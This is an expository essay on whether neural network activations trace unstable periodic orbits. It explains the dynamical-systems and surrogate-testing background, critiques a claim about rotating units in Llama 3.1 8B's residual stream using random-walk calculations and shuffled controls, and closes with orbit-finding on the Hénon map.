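# Unstable periodic orbits in neural network activations: real dynamics or artefacts of analysis

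## What a periodic orbit is, and when a neural network can have one

An unstable periodic orbit is a cycle of states that a system repeats forever if it starts exactly on the cycle, and drifts away from if it starts slightly off. Physicists use such cycles to describe chaotic motion, which never settles down, in systems such as weather models and turbulent fluids. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) reported that single coordinates of a language model's internal state trace unstable periodic orbits through the model's layers. This would be surprising if true, but the plots may have a more ordinary explanation. Telling which is right requires a definition of the orbit, some idea of whether that definition covers language models, and a little statistics.

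### Maps, cycles and multipliers

The state of a system is the set of numbers that, together with the system's rule, fixes what happens next: angle and speed for a pendulum, the number of animals for a simple population model. A map is a rule that turns the present state into the next one. If the rule stays the same at every step, the map is autonomous, and the starting state alone then fixes the whole future. The sequence of states that follows is a trajectory. (Many textbooks call any trajectory an orbit, whether or not it repeats, so the bare word "orbit" promises very little.)

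A periodic orbit is a set of states that repeated applications of the same map pass through in a fixed order, returning exactly to the starting state after k steps. The number k is the period, and an orbit of period 1 is a fixed point, a state that the map leaves unchanged.

The logistic map, a simple model of population growth, shows how this works. In one version the rule is x → 4x(1−x), for x between 0 and 1. From 0.2, the next values are 0.64, 0.922, 0.289, 0.822 and 0.585, with no obvious pattern. A state x returns after two steps if applying the rule twice gives x again, which is a fourth-degree equation. Two of its solutions, 0 and 0.75, are fixed points, which already return after one step. The other two solve 16x² − 20x + 5 = 0 and are (5 ± √5)/8, or about 0.345 and 0.905. The map sends each of them to the other, so they form an orbit of period 2.

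A trajectory that starts close to this orbit moves away from it. The map multiplies a small deviation near any point x by the map's slope there, which is 4 − 8x. The slope is about 1.236 at the lower point and about −3.236 at the upper one, so a full cycle multiplies the deviation by their product, exactly −4, which is called the orbit's multiplier. An error of one millionth becomes four millionths on the opposite side after one cycle and sixteen millionths after two. After eight cycles it is several hundredths, too large for the trajectory to count as following the orbit. An ordinary computer keeps about sixteen digits and cannot store √5 exactly, so even a trajectory started as close to the orbit as the computer allows leaves it after about fifty steps. The orbit exists, since a quadratic equation gives its two points, but a trajectory stays on it only if it lands there exactly.

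Changing the 4 in the rule to 3.3 makes the period-2 orbit stable. Its points are now at about 0.479 and 0.824, and its multiplier is about −0.29, so deviations shrink and nearly every starting point ends up on the cycle. Running the map for a while is enough to find a stable orbit like this one, but an unstable orbit has to be searched for, and most problems with orbit claims come from that search.

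When the state has more than one number, a small deviation can point in many directions. The derivative of the k-step map is then a matrix, and the multipliers are its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks deviations along its eigenvectors. The orbit is unstable if even one multiplier is larger than 1 in absolute value. The others can all be smaller than 1, and trajectories then approach the orbit along most directions and leave it along a few.

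### Why physicists study orbits that nothing stays on

Chaos is motion that follows an exact rule and stays within bounds, yet never repeats and rapidly magnifies small differences. The states on which such motion ends up form a chaotic attractor. *Equilibria, periodic orbits and computing them* (2019) argues that every periodic orbit inside a chaotic attractor must be unstable, because a stable orbit would eventually capture the motion and make it periodic. It also says that periodic orbits fill the attractor densely, meaning that every chaotic state has a point of some periodic orbit within any given distance, however small. For example, in the logistic map with its parameter set to 4, exactly 2 starting points return to themselves after one step, 4 after two steps and 2^k after k steps, and all of these cycles are unstable.

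A chaotic trajectory is always close to some periodic orbit. It follows that orbit for a while, which physicists call shadowing. Because the orbit is unstable, the trajectory then leaves it and approaches another. *Heterogeneity of the Attractor of the Lorenz '96 Model* (2023), which concerns a simplified model of the atmosphere, describes the trajectory as scattering continuously from the neighbourhood of one orbit to that of the next. Cvitanovic (1991), in *Periodic orbits as the skeleton of classical and quantum chaos*, used this picture to calculate properties of the whole chaotic system by summing over its periodic orbits. The short orbits contribute most to these sums.

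*Using Unstable Periodic Orbits to Understand Blocking Behaviour* (2025) studies an atmospheric model whose trajectory moves between two clusters of states, sometimes staying up to 1,000 days in one or 600 in the other. It counts how often each known orbit shadows the trajectory during long stays in a single cluster, and finds distinct groups of orbits. One group is active mainly just after the trajectory enters the cluster, another in the middle of the stay, and another shortly before it leaves. The shadowing is approximate because the search found only a small selection of the model's orbits. Even so, knowing which orbit the trajectory is near gives some indication of what the model's weather will do next.

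This works only because the rule does not change. When the trajectory returns to the same neighbourhood months later, the same rule acts on it, so at first it moves roughly as it did before.

### Three kinds of time in a language model

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Most such models are transformers, a type of neural network built as a stack of layers. Each token position has a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts as the token's embedding, its learned numerical code. Each layer then changes the vector in two steps. An attention block brings in information from other positions, and an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, a small network) processes each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector, so at any depth it is the original embedding plus the sum of all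 earlier layers' outputs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes the process as an update rule, which in plain notation is

x(l+1) = x(l) + f_l(x(l)).

Here x(l) is the residual stream at all token positions after l layers, and f_l is what the next layer adds. The vector at one position is only part of the state, because attention makes its next value depend on the vectors at other positions.

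A single coordinate of the vector, or unit, is an even smaller part, and a somewhat arbitrary one. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate its axes, and the matrices that act on it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. A genuine periodic orbit is a closed loop in the full state space, and it stays closed under any such rotation. But a repeated value in one unit doesn't show that the full state has repeated, since one unit out of 4,096 can return to an earlier value while the other 4,095 have changed.

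The most obvious candidate for time in a neural network is depth, with one step per layer (or per block) during a single pass through the network. Fernando and Guitchounts treated depth as time, though they acknowledged that transformers lack the inherent time evolution of recurrent networks.

Other models repeat a block of layers, so the number of the repeat can serve as time. In the looped model of Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, a few opening layers turn the text into an embedded input e. A core block R then repeatedly updates a hidden state s, according to s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)), and some closing layers convert the last state into probabilities. The large version has eight distinct layers, four of them in the core, so a pass with 32 repeats of the core is as deep as 132 ordinary layers. The input e enters at every repeat but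 does not change, so for a given text the map from s to R(e, s) is autonomous. Geiping and colleagues also tried a core that received the number of the current step as an additional input, which would have made the map differ between steps. They dropped it because it made the final state depend too much on the starting state.

Time can also be counted by how often the model's output becomes its next input. A chatbot does this when it writes, appending each new token to the text and running again. In ordinary generation, the state is the whole text so far. Farid notes that this text only gets longer, so it never returns to an earlier state, and that a chatbot stuck on one phrase is repeating only its recent tokens. Tokens are also discrete, so there is no small deviation for a multiplier to measure. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) removed both obstacles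 with a loop in which a single vector follows a fixed prompt. At each step, the model computes its next-token probabilities, and the average of all token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities, replaces the vector. Only this vector changes, and its length is fixed, so in the study's smallest model the loop is an autonomous map on lists of 896 numbers.

The textbook definition applies directly to the looped model and to Jones's loop. In both, one can ask whether some state returns exactly to itself after k steps, and compute its multipliers from the derivative of the k-step map. The question is well posed even if the only such state turns out to be a stable fixed point. In Jones's loop, a weighted average of embeddings always lies inside the region that the embeddings span, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point.

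### What a return means when every layer is different

Whether the state follows a periodic orbit is not a well-posed question across the layers of an ordinary transformer, because each layer has its own weights and hence its own map. Under an autonomous map, which is the same at every step, a state that returns exactly to an earlier value must repeat the same cycle forever. An exact return across layers guarantees nothing about the next step. Suppose the first layer adds 1 to a number, the second subtracts 1 and the third adds 5. Starting from 0, the state runs 0, 1, 0, 5. The second 0 goes to 5 instead of 1 because the third layer applies a different map from the first.

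If each layer of the toy network adds a preset number, the activations can follow any path, including a spiral of ten turns. Each layer has slope 1, so small deviations neither grow nor shrink, and the spiral is not unstable. The shape of a path is therefore not enough to show that an orbit exists or that it is unstable.

Mathematicians do define cycles for rules that change with time. Luís and Rodrigues (2016), in *Global stability in some one-dimensional non-autonomous discrete periodic population models*, define them for repeating sequences of maps, such as a summer rule and a winter rule that act on a population in turn. A transformer's layers are not such a sequence, because they run once and stop. Luís and Rodrigues also mention the standard method of turning a changing rule into a fixed one by including the current rule in the state. In a transformer, the state would then include the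 layer number, which only increases, so no state recurs. Feeding the last layer's output back into the first would create a feedback loop of the kind Jones studied, but an ordinary forward pass has no such loop.

Language models have between 6 and about 100 layers by Farid's count, so notions that concern long-run behaviour, such as attractors, need finite-time replacements. *Limitations of the asymptotic approach to dynamics* (2018) makes the general case for these, with examples of changes in behaviour over a limited time that the classical theory misses. *Linearization of Hyperbolic Finite-Time Processes* (2011) develops several, including the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which means that instability, at least, can be defined across layers. The exponent is the logarithm of the factor by which the most sensitive small deviation grows between two chosen moments, divided by the time elapsed.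 According to *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), Storm and colleagues had already computed such exponents from the layer derivatives of simpler networks, and found that the largest values lined up with decision boundaries, the borders between inputs that a network classifies differently.

"Orbit" could be given a working definition for paths across layers, much as Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) give one for "basin" in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*. In textbooks, a basin is the set of starting states that end up at the same attractor. Nishikawa and colleagues use the term for a set of states that lead to the same output through the remaining layers, and they state openly that this is not a basin in the strict sense. For an orbit, the full residual stream would have to return to within some small distance of an earlier state, with the distance fixed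 beforehand, and then stay close to its earlier path for at least another round. The derivatives of the layers in between would show how fast neighbouring paths separate. A path that met these conditions could reasonably be called an orbit, but the term would only describe one run of fixed length and would not imply that the path would return again. Some paths will meet loose conditions by accident, so one would also have to know how often that happens.

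### Null hypotheses, surrogates and small p-values

A null hypothesis is a specific, uninteresting explanation of the data, such as "these values came in random order". If it is precise enough to simulate, one can use it to generate artificial series, called surrogate data. *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (2015) describes surrogate data as satisfying the null hypothesis and sharing certain other properties with the real series, including its length, because short series cause their own statistical problems. Physicists have several methods for making surrogate data, which differ in which properties of the real series they preserve.

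The test itself is simple. Choose a statistic, meaning one number that should be high if the claim is true, and compute it for the real series and for B surrogates in exactly the same way. Let b be the number of surrogates that score at least as high as the real series. The Monte Carlo p-value is then

p = (1 + b)/(1 + B).

The added ones follow from the logic of the test. If the null hypothesis is true, the real series is one more draw from the same source as the surrogates, so it is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. Its chance of landing in the top b + 1 places is therefore (b + 1)/(B + 1). Phipson and Smyth (2010) made this argument in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* because many geneticists were computing b/B instead. Their formula shows that, with 20 surrogates and a 5% threshold, using b/B rejects a true null hypothesis 9.5% of the time. *More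 Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) again explains that the extra one keeps p above zero and the test valid for finite samples.

If the real series scores higher than all 19 of its surrogates, p is 1/20, or 0.05, so *Surrogate time series* gives 19 as the minimum for a one-sided test at the usual 95% level (39 if a deviation in either direction counts). With 1,000 surrogates, the smallest possible p is 1/1001, a little under 0.001, whatever the data. That is strong evidence in a single test, but some results this extreme will occur by chance when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth calculate that with 30,000 genes and 1,000 permutations for each, about 30 genes will score higher than every permutation by chance. By the same arithmetic, separate tests of 4,096 units in a residual stream would produce about four such results.

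A worse mistake is to read too much into the rejection. Suppose we take a year of daily temperatures, measure how closely each day resembles the day before, and compare the result with 1,000 random shuffles of the days. The real year will show a closer resemblance than every shuffle, giving p = 1/1001. We can safely conclude that the days did not come in random order, but not that the temperature follows a periodic orbit of some map, because any slowly changing series would pass the same test. Using a million shuffles would shrink the p-value without ruling out any other explanation. *Detecting Nonlinearity in Data with Long Coherence Times* likewise interprets a rejection only as inconsistency with the null hypothesis being tested, and concedes that interesting null hypotheses are hard to formulate and often harder to simulate. Even a carefully built surrogate can mislead. *Nonlinear time-series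 analysis revisited* warns that a difference between data and surrogates may arise because the process changed during the recording, rather than from the nonlinearity the test was meant to detect. This concern applies to the layers of a transformer, where the process changes at every step.

A claim that a system has a particular periodic orbit can be wrong because no such orbit exists. For example, the map x → x/2 has no orbit of period 2, since 0 is the only state that ever returns to itself. Algebra is enough to show this, and in larger systems a numerical search can sometimes determine whether an orbit exists.

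The test can also be inconclusive. The logistic map has a period-2 orbit, but a record of ten steps may never come near it, so failing to find an orbit in a short record is weak evidence that none exists. A positive result is also weak evidence for an orbit if the surrogates lacked some ordinary property, such as smoothness, that would have produced the same score.

The term "periodic orbit" may not apply to a network's activations, because no single map takes each state to the next. In that case, more data of the same kind will not help, even if the measurements are accurate and the p-value is correct. Anyone who claims to have found a periodic orbit then has to say which weaker property they mean and test for that.

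## The claim: rotating units in the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B

In February 2025, Fernando and Guitchounts plotted how single units of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, change with depth. They found that the average unit rotates nearly eleven times across the layers, and that the rotation disappears when the layers are put in random order. They concluded that the units trace unstable periodic orbits, which is a stronger property than the rotation they measured.

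There is little reason to doubt the number, but the same formula gives about eleven turns for a random walk, a series in which every step is independent of the steps before it. The shuffled control is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it would probably have given a result near zero for any series.

### From activations to a rotation count

The texts came from WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. Fernando and Guitchounts kept passages of 100 to 500 characters, ran the model on 1,000 of them and analysed only the last token of each. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 units. They recorded the stream before every attention block and every MLP block, so each unit has a series of 64 values. Consecutive values differ by the output of one sublayer.

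They then drew a phase portrait for every unit, with the unit's value on the horizontal axis and its gradient on the vertical axis. The gradient here is the rate at which the value changes from one sublayer to the next, not the derivative of a training loss, which is what the word usually means in machine learning. In the same kind of plot, with angle against speed, the swing of a frictionless pendulum appears as a closed loop. That loop is a genuine periodic orbit because angle and speed together are the pendulum's whole state, whereas a unit's value and gradient are only a small part of the transformer's state.

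To count rotations, they drew an arrow from each point of the portrait to the next and measured its angle θ. The change of angle between one arrow and the next, taken the short way round, is Δθ. The number of rotations is the sum of these changes divided by a full turn:

R = (1/2π) Σ Δθ(l).

With 64 points there are 63 arrows and 62 changes of angle. Fernando and Guitchounts first shifted each portrait to start at the origin, which does not affect R because the arrows are differences between points. So R measures how often the direction of travel turns, even if the path does not go round any particular place. For example, a pen drawing a row of loops across a page makes one full turn per loop and ends up far from where it started.

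The 4,096 units averaged 10.74 rotations. As a control, the order of the layers was shuffled 1,000 times for each unit, and the same count then averaged about zero.

### The case for real dynamics

Fernando and Guitchounts report rotation in most units, and the average is far from the control's. This is stronger evidence than a few striking portraits, which anyone could find by looking through 4,096 plots. They also mention that a preliminary analysis of Google's Gemma 2 gave similar results, though they did not show the data. If the pattern holds in models trained by different companies, it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

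They also correlated each unit's values at one sublayer, across the 1,000 texts, with its values at the next sublayer. The correlations were already above 0.8 in the earliest layers and rose in later ones. They considered this surprising, because the residual stream has no privileged basis and single coordinates might have been meaningless. The high correlations at least show that a unit has some continuity, so it is sensible to plot its course through the layers.

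A residual stream would have this continuity even if its blocks wrote noise, however, because each block adds to what is already there. In a random walk that starts at zero and has steps of equal average size, the correlation across many repetitions between the positions after l and l+1 steps is √(l/(l+1)). That is 0.82 after two steps, 0.95 after ten and 0.99 after fifty. The high and rising correlations therefore mainly show that the stream accumulates, which its architecture guarantees, and are weak evidence for anything more specific.

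Fernando and Guitchounts ran an intervention they called teleporting. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to reduce the stream to a plane. They laid out a grid of points on this plane, typically ten by ten, and converted each point back into a vector of 4,096 numbers. They then gave the model a line from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* ("I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that."), replaced the stream at the input of a chosen layer with one of these vectors, and tracked it over the next 12 sublayers. If the model's usual path attracts nearby states, the displaced stream should drift back towards it.

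The residual stream recovered fairly well after interventions at layers 7, 15 and 23. After interventions at layer 0, it behaved erratically and often ended up far from its usual path. Interventions at layer 31 had an even more drastic effect, but hardly any layers remain after that point for the stream to recover. Fernando and Guitchounts interpret these results as a sign that the model develops stable channels that correct errors.

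In their shorter account for the 2025 conference on Cognitive Computational Neuroscience (CCN), Fernando and Guitchounts describe the pattern differently. They report a pull towards the initial states at layers 0 and 7, and systematic flows at later layers that lead elsewhere. The two descriptions may be compatible, since a stream could start back towards its old path and still finish far away. But layer 0 is the erratic case in the longer account and an example of attraction in the shorter one, and they call the result preliminary in the abstract.

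The intervention was also drastic. A teleported vector matches a real one only in its position on the plane, and in every other direction it has the average value over all layers and texts. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that the model might respond differently to subtler changes. Later work on other models gives some reason for caution about attraction too. *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (2026) reconstructs the local flow of the residual stream in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, and looks for critical directions, in which the flow nearly stops. Of 111 candidates, 91 were saddles (which attract from some sides and repel towards others), 11 were repelling and only 9 were attracting. The study calls the flow "transient and transport-like", though it describes its own maps as qualitative. It also finds that the local flow is often rotational, so something in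 a transformer may well rotate. But this rotation describes how neighbouring states move relative to each other, whereas the count of 10.74 comes from plotting one unit against its own rate of change.

Even if the attraction is real, it would support a stable path, whereas the units' orbits are claimed to be unstable. Fernando and Guitchounts did not test whether nearby states move away from any of the units' loops.

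### From rotation to orbit

The paper's claim is much stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. In the abstract and the list of contributions, the units "trace" unstable periodic orbits. In the results, their rotations are "characteristic of" such orbits, and the caption of the relevant figure uses "akin to". In the discussion, the dynamics are only "reminiscent of" them.

The weaker wording fits the evidence better. Even the looser definition of an orbit across layers requires the full residual stream to come back close to an earlier state. Fernando and Guitchounts did not check for such a return, either by measuring distances between the stream's states at different depths or by looking in the two-dimensional portraits, where it would have been easier to find.

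Their description of the portraits makes a return unlikely. The loops often spiral outwards and grow on both axes, many units circle several different centres in turn, and the paths are rather rough, with abrupt changes of direction from one sublayer to the next. An unstable cycle can produce an outward spiral, since a trajectory in the plane that starts slightly outside the cycle will spiral away from it. But we would then expect the path to stay close to a single closed loop for a few rounds and to leave it at a steady rate. A spiral around an unstable fixed point would also look much the same.

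There is also a more mundane explanation for the growth. Activations in this model get larger with depth, and so do the changes between sublayers, most steeply in the last third of the network. Larger activations stretch the portrait horizontally, and larger changes stretch it vertically. Any path that fluctuates will therefore make bigger loops in later layers, even if there is no unstable periodic orbit.

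The paper's pictures of the whole stream are also evidence against recurrence. Fernando and Guitchounts trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, to reduce each snapshot to two numbers. The average path they describe in this compressed space curves at first, then straightens and keeps going, moving further with each successive layer. If the full stream returned to an earlier state, its compressed version would return too, because the encoder gives identical inputs identical codes.

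Testing for instability would require a multiplier, or at least a finite-time growth rate computed from the derivatives of the layers. The 2025 paper calculates neither, and its use of "unstable" seems to be based on the outward spiral. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, a later study by the same authors, does compute these derivatives and describes rotational modes in them.

### Why paths in this plane turn clockwise

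The vertical axis of the phase portrait shows the rate of change of the value on the horizontal axis, so the two axes are not independent. On a smooth curve, the value rises when the rate is positive and falls when it is negative, so the path moves to the right above the horizontal axis and to the left below it, which makes it run clockwise.

The simplest example is a unit whose values repeat the sequence 0, 1, 0, −1. If we take the gradient as half the difference between the next value and the previous one, the four (value, gradient) points are (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0). The path therefore runs clockwise, from top to right to bottom to left. Turning the series upside down or running it backwards also gives a clockwise path, and no choice of values will produce a steady anticlockwise circle.

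The rotation count has the same bias. For a smooth curve, the arrow along the path points right while the value rises and left while it falls. At a peak the rate is dropping through zero, so the arrow points straight down, and at a trough it points straight up. Right, down, left and up make one clockwise turn. The arrow therefore makes half a turn at every peak and every trough, however irregularly they are spaced, and the number of rotations is half the number of times the curve changes direction.

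Read this way, 10.74 rotations mean that the average unit switches between rising and falling at least about 21 times over 64 snapshots. This is a real finding, because a unit that climbed to its final value without ever falling back would score close to zero, even if it climbed in very uneven jumps. The count supports Fernando and Guitchounts's remark that the units do more than grow in a straight line.

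But frequent changes of direction do not amount to a cycle. A sine wave with a period of slightly under six sublayers would score 10.74, and so would a jagged series with the same number of peaks at random places. (With the formula as printed, clockwise turns actually come out negative. Since the published average is positive, the authors presumably reversed the sign somewhere.)

### A random walk makes eleven turns

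The calculation below estimates how many rotations to expect from a unit with no rotational dynamics. It is not in the paper or any other source. It applies the published formula to a random walk of 64 points, a natural model of a stream in which each sublayer's addition is unrelated to the previous one.

Let a(l) be the value of the walk at sublayer l, and let e(l) = a(l) − a(l−1) be its steps. The steps are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and equal variance. Suppose also that the gradient is a central difference, half the gap between the next value and the previous one, as in the example above. In terms of the steps it is

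g(l) = (e(l) + e(l+1))/2.

The arrow from point l to point l+1 then has the components

(e(l+1), (e(l+2) − e(l))/2),

and the arrow after it has

(e(l+2), (e(l+3) − e(l+1))/2).

The direction of travel crosses the vertical whenever the first component changes sign, and a full turn contains two such crossings, so the rotation can be worked out from how often crossings happen and which way they go. The first components of successive arrows, e(l+1) and e(l+2), are independent, so they have opposite signs with probability 1/2.

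Given a crossing, the turn is clockwise if

e(l+1)e(l+3) + e(l)e(l+2) < e(l+1)² + e(l+2)².

This is the condition that the second arrow lies clockwise of the first, written in terms of the steps. Once e(l+1) and e(l+2) are fixed, the left side is Gaussian with mean zero, because e(l) and e(l+3) are still random. We measure all steps in units of their standard deviation and write r for √(e(l+1)² + e(l+2)²), the combined length of the two middle steps. The left side has standard deviation r and the right side equals r². The probability of a clockwise crossing is therefore Φ(r), the chance that a standard normal variable falls below r.

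Since r is always positive, this probability is always more than one half. To average it over all walks, note that r exceeds a given number z ≥ 0 with probability exp(−z²/2). Averaging this over the size of a standard normal variable gives 1/√2, and the mean of Φ(r) follows as

1/2 + 1/(2√2) ≈ 0.854.

About 85% of crossings are clockwise and 15% are anticlockwise, a net surplus of 1/√2. Crossings occur at half of all steps and each contributes half a turn, so the walk turns clockwise at an average rate of

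1/2 × 1/2 × 1/√2 = 1/(4√2) ≈ 0.177 turns per step.

Over 62 changes of angle that comes to 10.96 rotations. The measured average in Llama was 10.74.

The random walk also explains why the pattern was so widespread. Counts would vary around eleven, but typically by only a few turns, so nearly all of 4,096 random walks would have a clearly clockwise count. The consistency across units is therefore unimpressive, since unstructured data would show it too.

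The closeness of the two numbers does not deserve much weight. The methods section does not give the formula for the gradient. Central differences are a common default in numerical software, but with forward differences (the next value minus the present one), the same walk would make only about 8 turns. The section also does not specify whether each unit's series is an average over the 1,000 texts or comes from a single text, and one could be more jagged than the other.

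Real steps also aren't independent or equal in size. If successive blocks tend to push a unit the same way, it will change direction less often and its count will fall. If they tend to cancel each other's changes, the count will rise. Fernando and Guitchounts found that MLP blocks change the stream more than attention blocks do. In a walk whose steps alternate between large and very small, the rate drops towards one eighth of a turn per step, or just under 8 turns in total. The gradual growth of the steps with depth should matter much less, since rescaling a unit stretches both axes equally and doesn't change the direction of any turn.

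The calculation does not show that the residual stream is a random walk. A forward pass is deterministic, so the same text and weights always give the same activations. "Random" here only means that knowing one step would not help to predict the next. The measured stream clearly differs from the simple walk in some respects. It speeds up in the later layers, which a walk with equal steps would not do. The mutual information between successive values of a unit, a measure of how much knowing one helps to predict the other, also fell sharply in the early layers, while in a Gaussian walk it would rise along with the correlation. Some units may even have real oscillations, but the rotation count cannot be used to detect them because it is about the same with and without them.

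### A control that was bound to come out near zero

If a random walk turns eleven times, Fernando and Guitchounts's control should have exposed the problem. They randomly permuted the layers, which they write kept the distribution of activations while disrupting any systematic rotation. The result was about zero. In a sense, this shows that the turning depends on the true order of the layers, but it also makes it unclear exactly what they shuffled.

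One possible control is to shuffle a unit's 64 values and recompute the gradient from the shuffled series. This control would still show rotation. In a shuffled series, the middle of any three successive values is the highest or lowest with probability 2/3, so the series changes direction even more often than a random walk. For white noise (independent Gaussian values), the published formula gives about 15 turns with central differences and about 12 with forward differences. Shuffled activations have a different distribution, but they would still have the clockwise bias and would probably make about a dozen turns.

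The other way is to compute the value and gradient first, in the true layer order, and then shuffle the resulting points of the portrait. Each value keeps its original gradient, but the path visits the points in a random order. The average over all possible orders must then be zero, whatever the data, because each order has a reverse that retraces the same path backwards, turning every clockwise turn into an anticlockwise one of the same size. Single shuffles can give results above or below zero, but the average of 1,000 will be close to zero.

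The expected counts, again calculated from the published formula, are as follows.

| Series | Central differences | Forward differences |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | about 11 | about 8 |
| White noise, gradient computed from the noise itself | about 15 | about 12 |
| Any series, value and gradient shuffled together | 0 | 0 |

A control near zero therefore suggests that the authors shuffled value and gradient together. The paper mentions only a permutation of the layer order, but the analysis code would show whether they did this.

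If the inference is right, the control removed too much. In a jointly shuffled portrait, the gradient at each point no longer comes from the values next to it on the path. The shuffle destroys both any real rotation in the unit and the link between the two axes that makes even a random walk turn clockwise, so the comparison cannot show which of them produced the turns. A random walk put through the same procedure would show about eleven turns against a control of zero, and would pass the test as easily as Llama did.

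More permutations would not help, just as they would not help with the shuffled year of temperatures. The stream carries its earlier contents forward at every step, so nobody would expect its values to be in random order. A fairer control would shuffle the steps, add them up again and then compute the gradient, which would preserve both the accumulation and the link between the axes.

### How the claim has fared since

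Fernando and Guitchounts left the unstable periodic orbits out of their later CCN abstract. Its summary is nearly identical to the February paper's, but the sentence about activations that accelerate and grow denser no longer goes on to mention the orbits. They also left out the phase portraits and the rotation count. They kept the correlations and the teleporting experiment, and they refer readers to the longer paper.

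Other researchers have mostly cited the paper for its less contentious measurements. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026), which fits a linear rule to the changes between layers, credits it with treating the residual stream as a dynamical system and reporting how velocity and acceleration vary across depth. Farid's November 2026 review of about 200 papers also mentions its report of smooth changes in individual units from layer to layer.

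The review also contains a table of fifteen concepts from nonlinear dynamics, with a column each for layers, training and text generation. Farid marks each entry as proved, measured or conjectured. In the row for periodic orbits, the training column lists two-step cycles of gradient descent, and the generation column lists the loops in which a model repeats the same phrase. The layers column has only a question mark, which means that Farid found no work that tests the concept there, although Farid cites the 2025 paper. The table has no other row for unstable orbits, though one could argue that they don't belong in this one, because its full label is "limit cycle (periodic orbit)" and the glossary reserves "limit cycle" for orbits that attract nearby trajectories.

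*From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (2026) studies idealised models in which tokens move like particles that attract or repel one another through attention. Its simulations with 60 particles give evidence of chaos, with small deviations growing in 26 directions. It conjectures that unstable structures, including periodic orbits, may explain why tokens form long-lived clusters that eventually break up. It leaves open whether anyone can find such structures in a trained model.

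## The Hénon map: how orbits are found where they are known to exist

Fernando and Guitchounts did not check whether any state in Llama returned, but physicists have developed several methods for finding returns in recorded data. Testing these methods on a system whose orbits mathematicians have already listed can help show how far to trust them. The standard example is the Hénon map, which has orbits of period 1 and period 2 but none of period 3, so any period-3 orbit a search finds is a mistake.

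### A map with a complete list of orbits

The astronomer Michel Hénon introduced the map in 1976 as a simpler version of the Lorenz system, a chaotic set of three differential equations. According to *From Poincaré to May* (2021), Hénon wanted to keep the way in which the Lorenz system stretches a region of states and folds it back over itself. With the usual settings, the map moves the point (x, y) to

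(1 − 1.4x² + y, 0.3x).

The new y is just 0.3 times the old x, so the rule can also be written for a single series of x values:

x(n+1) = 1 − 1.4x(n)² + 0.3x(n−1).

The state is therefore a pair of successive x values. Using earlier measurements in place of unmeasured coordinates is called delay embedding. In an experiment, researchers must choose how many values to include (the embedding dimension) and how far apart to take them (the delay). For the Hénon map, two successive values are exactly enough.

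At a fixed point x stays the same, so 1.4x² + 0.7x − 1 = 0. The solutions are about 0.631 and −1.131, and the first lies on the chaotic attractor. The derivative of the map is a matrix with rows (−2.8x, 1) and (0.3, 0), so the multipliers λ of a fixed point satisfy

λ² + 2.8xλ − 0.3 = 0.

At x = 0.631 the eigenvalues are about −1.924 and 0.156. A small deviation in the direction of the second shrinks to less than a thousandth of its size in four steps. In the direction of the first, it nearly doubles at every step and, because the eigenvalue is negative, switches to the other side of the fixed point.

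Suppose a series starts at the fixed point, 0.631, but the next value is 0.641, an error of one hundredth. The map continues it with 0.614, 0.665, 0.564, 0.754, 0.373, 1.031 and −0.376. The trajectory visibly swings around 0.631 for four or five steps, then moves far away. Starting ten thousand times closer to the fixed point would delay this by only about fourteen steps.

The same algebra gives an orbit of period 2, which alternates between 0.976 and −0.476 and has multipliers of about −3.01 and −0.03. Finding longer orbits requires a computer. *Systematic Computation of the Least Unstable Periodic Orbits in Chaotic Attractors* reports a calculation of all the map's orbits up to period 23, including 102 of period 16. The two fixed points were the most unstable of these orbits, measured by growth per step.

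### Close returns

The most direct method is to look for moments when the series nearly repeats itself. One chooses a small distance ε and searches for times i and periods p with

|x(i+p) − x(i)| < ε.

A histogram of the number of hits for each p should have peaks at the periods of the orbits that the trajectory visits most. Several hits in a row with the same p usually belong to one visit, and averaging over many visits to the same place gives an estimate of the orbit's position. Physicists used close returns in 1989 to find orbits in measurements of an oscillating chemical reaction.

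Near the Hénon map's fixed point, a deviation d along the unstable direction becomes −1.92d one step later, so successive values differ by about 2.92d. With ε = 0.01, a genuine period-1 hit therefore means that the trajectory was within about 0.003 of the fixed point. For a genuine hit on an orbit with multiplier Λ, the trajectory has to start within about ε/|Λ − 1| of that orbit. Since |Λ| tends to grow exponentially with the period, the trajectory has to come much closer to a long orbit than to a short one.

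There are more long orbits than short ones, but not enough to make up for this. In *Counting unstable periodic orbits in noisy chaotic systems*, Pei, Dolan and colleagues (1998) showed that the chance of meeting any orbit of period p falls roughly as exp(−Θp), where Θ is a constant for each system. Their close-return search gave Θ ≈ 0.32 for the Hénon map, so encounters become about 25 times rarer for every ten steps added to the period. They needed around a hundred million data points to follow the decline up to about period 30.

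A return in x is also weaker evidence than a return of the state. For example, when a Hénon trajectory reaches 0.631 from about −0.7, its next value is 0.23 instead of 0.631. Returns in x can also occur by chance, even among unrelated numbers. If the values were independent and spread evenly over a range 2.5 wide, roughly that of the Hénon map, two of them would differ by less than 0.01 about 0.8% of the time. A record of 1,000 values would contain about eight accidental returns at every short period.

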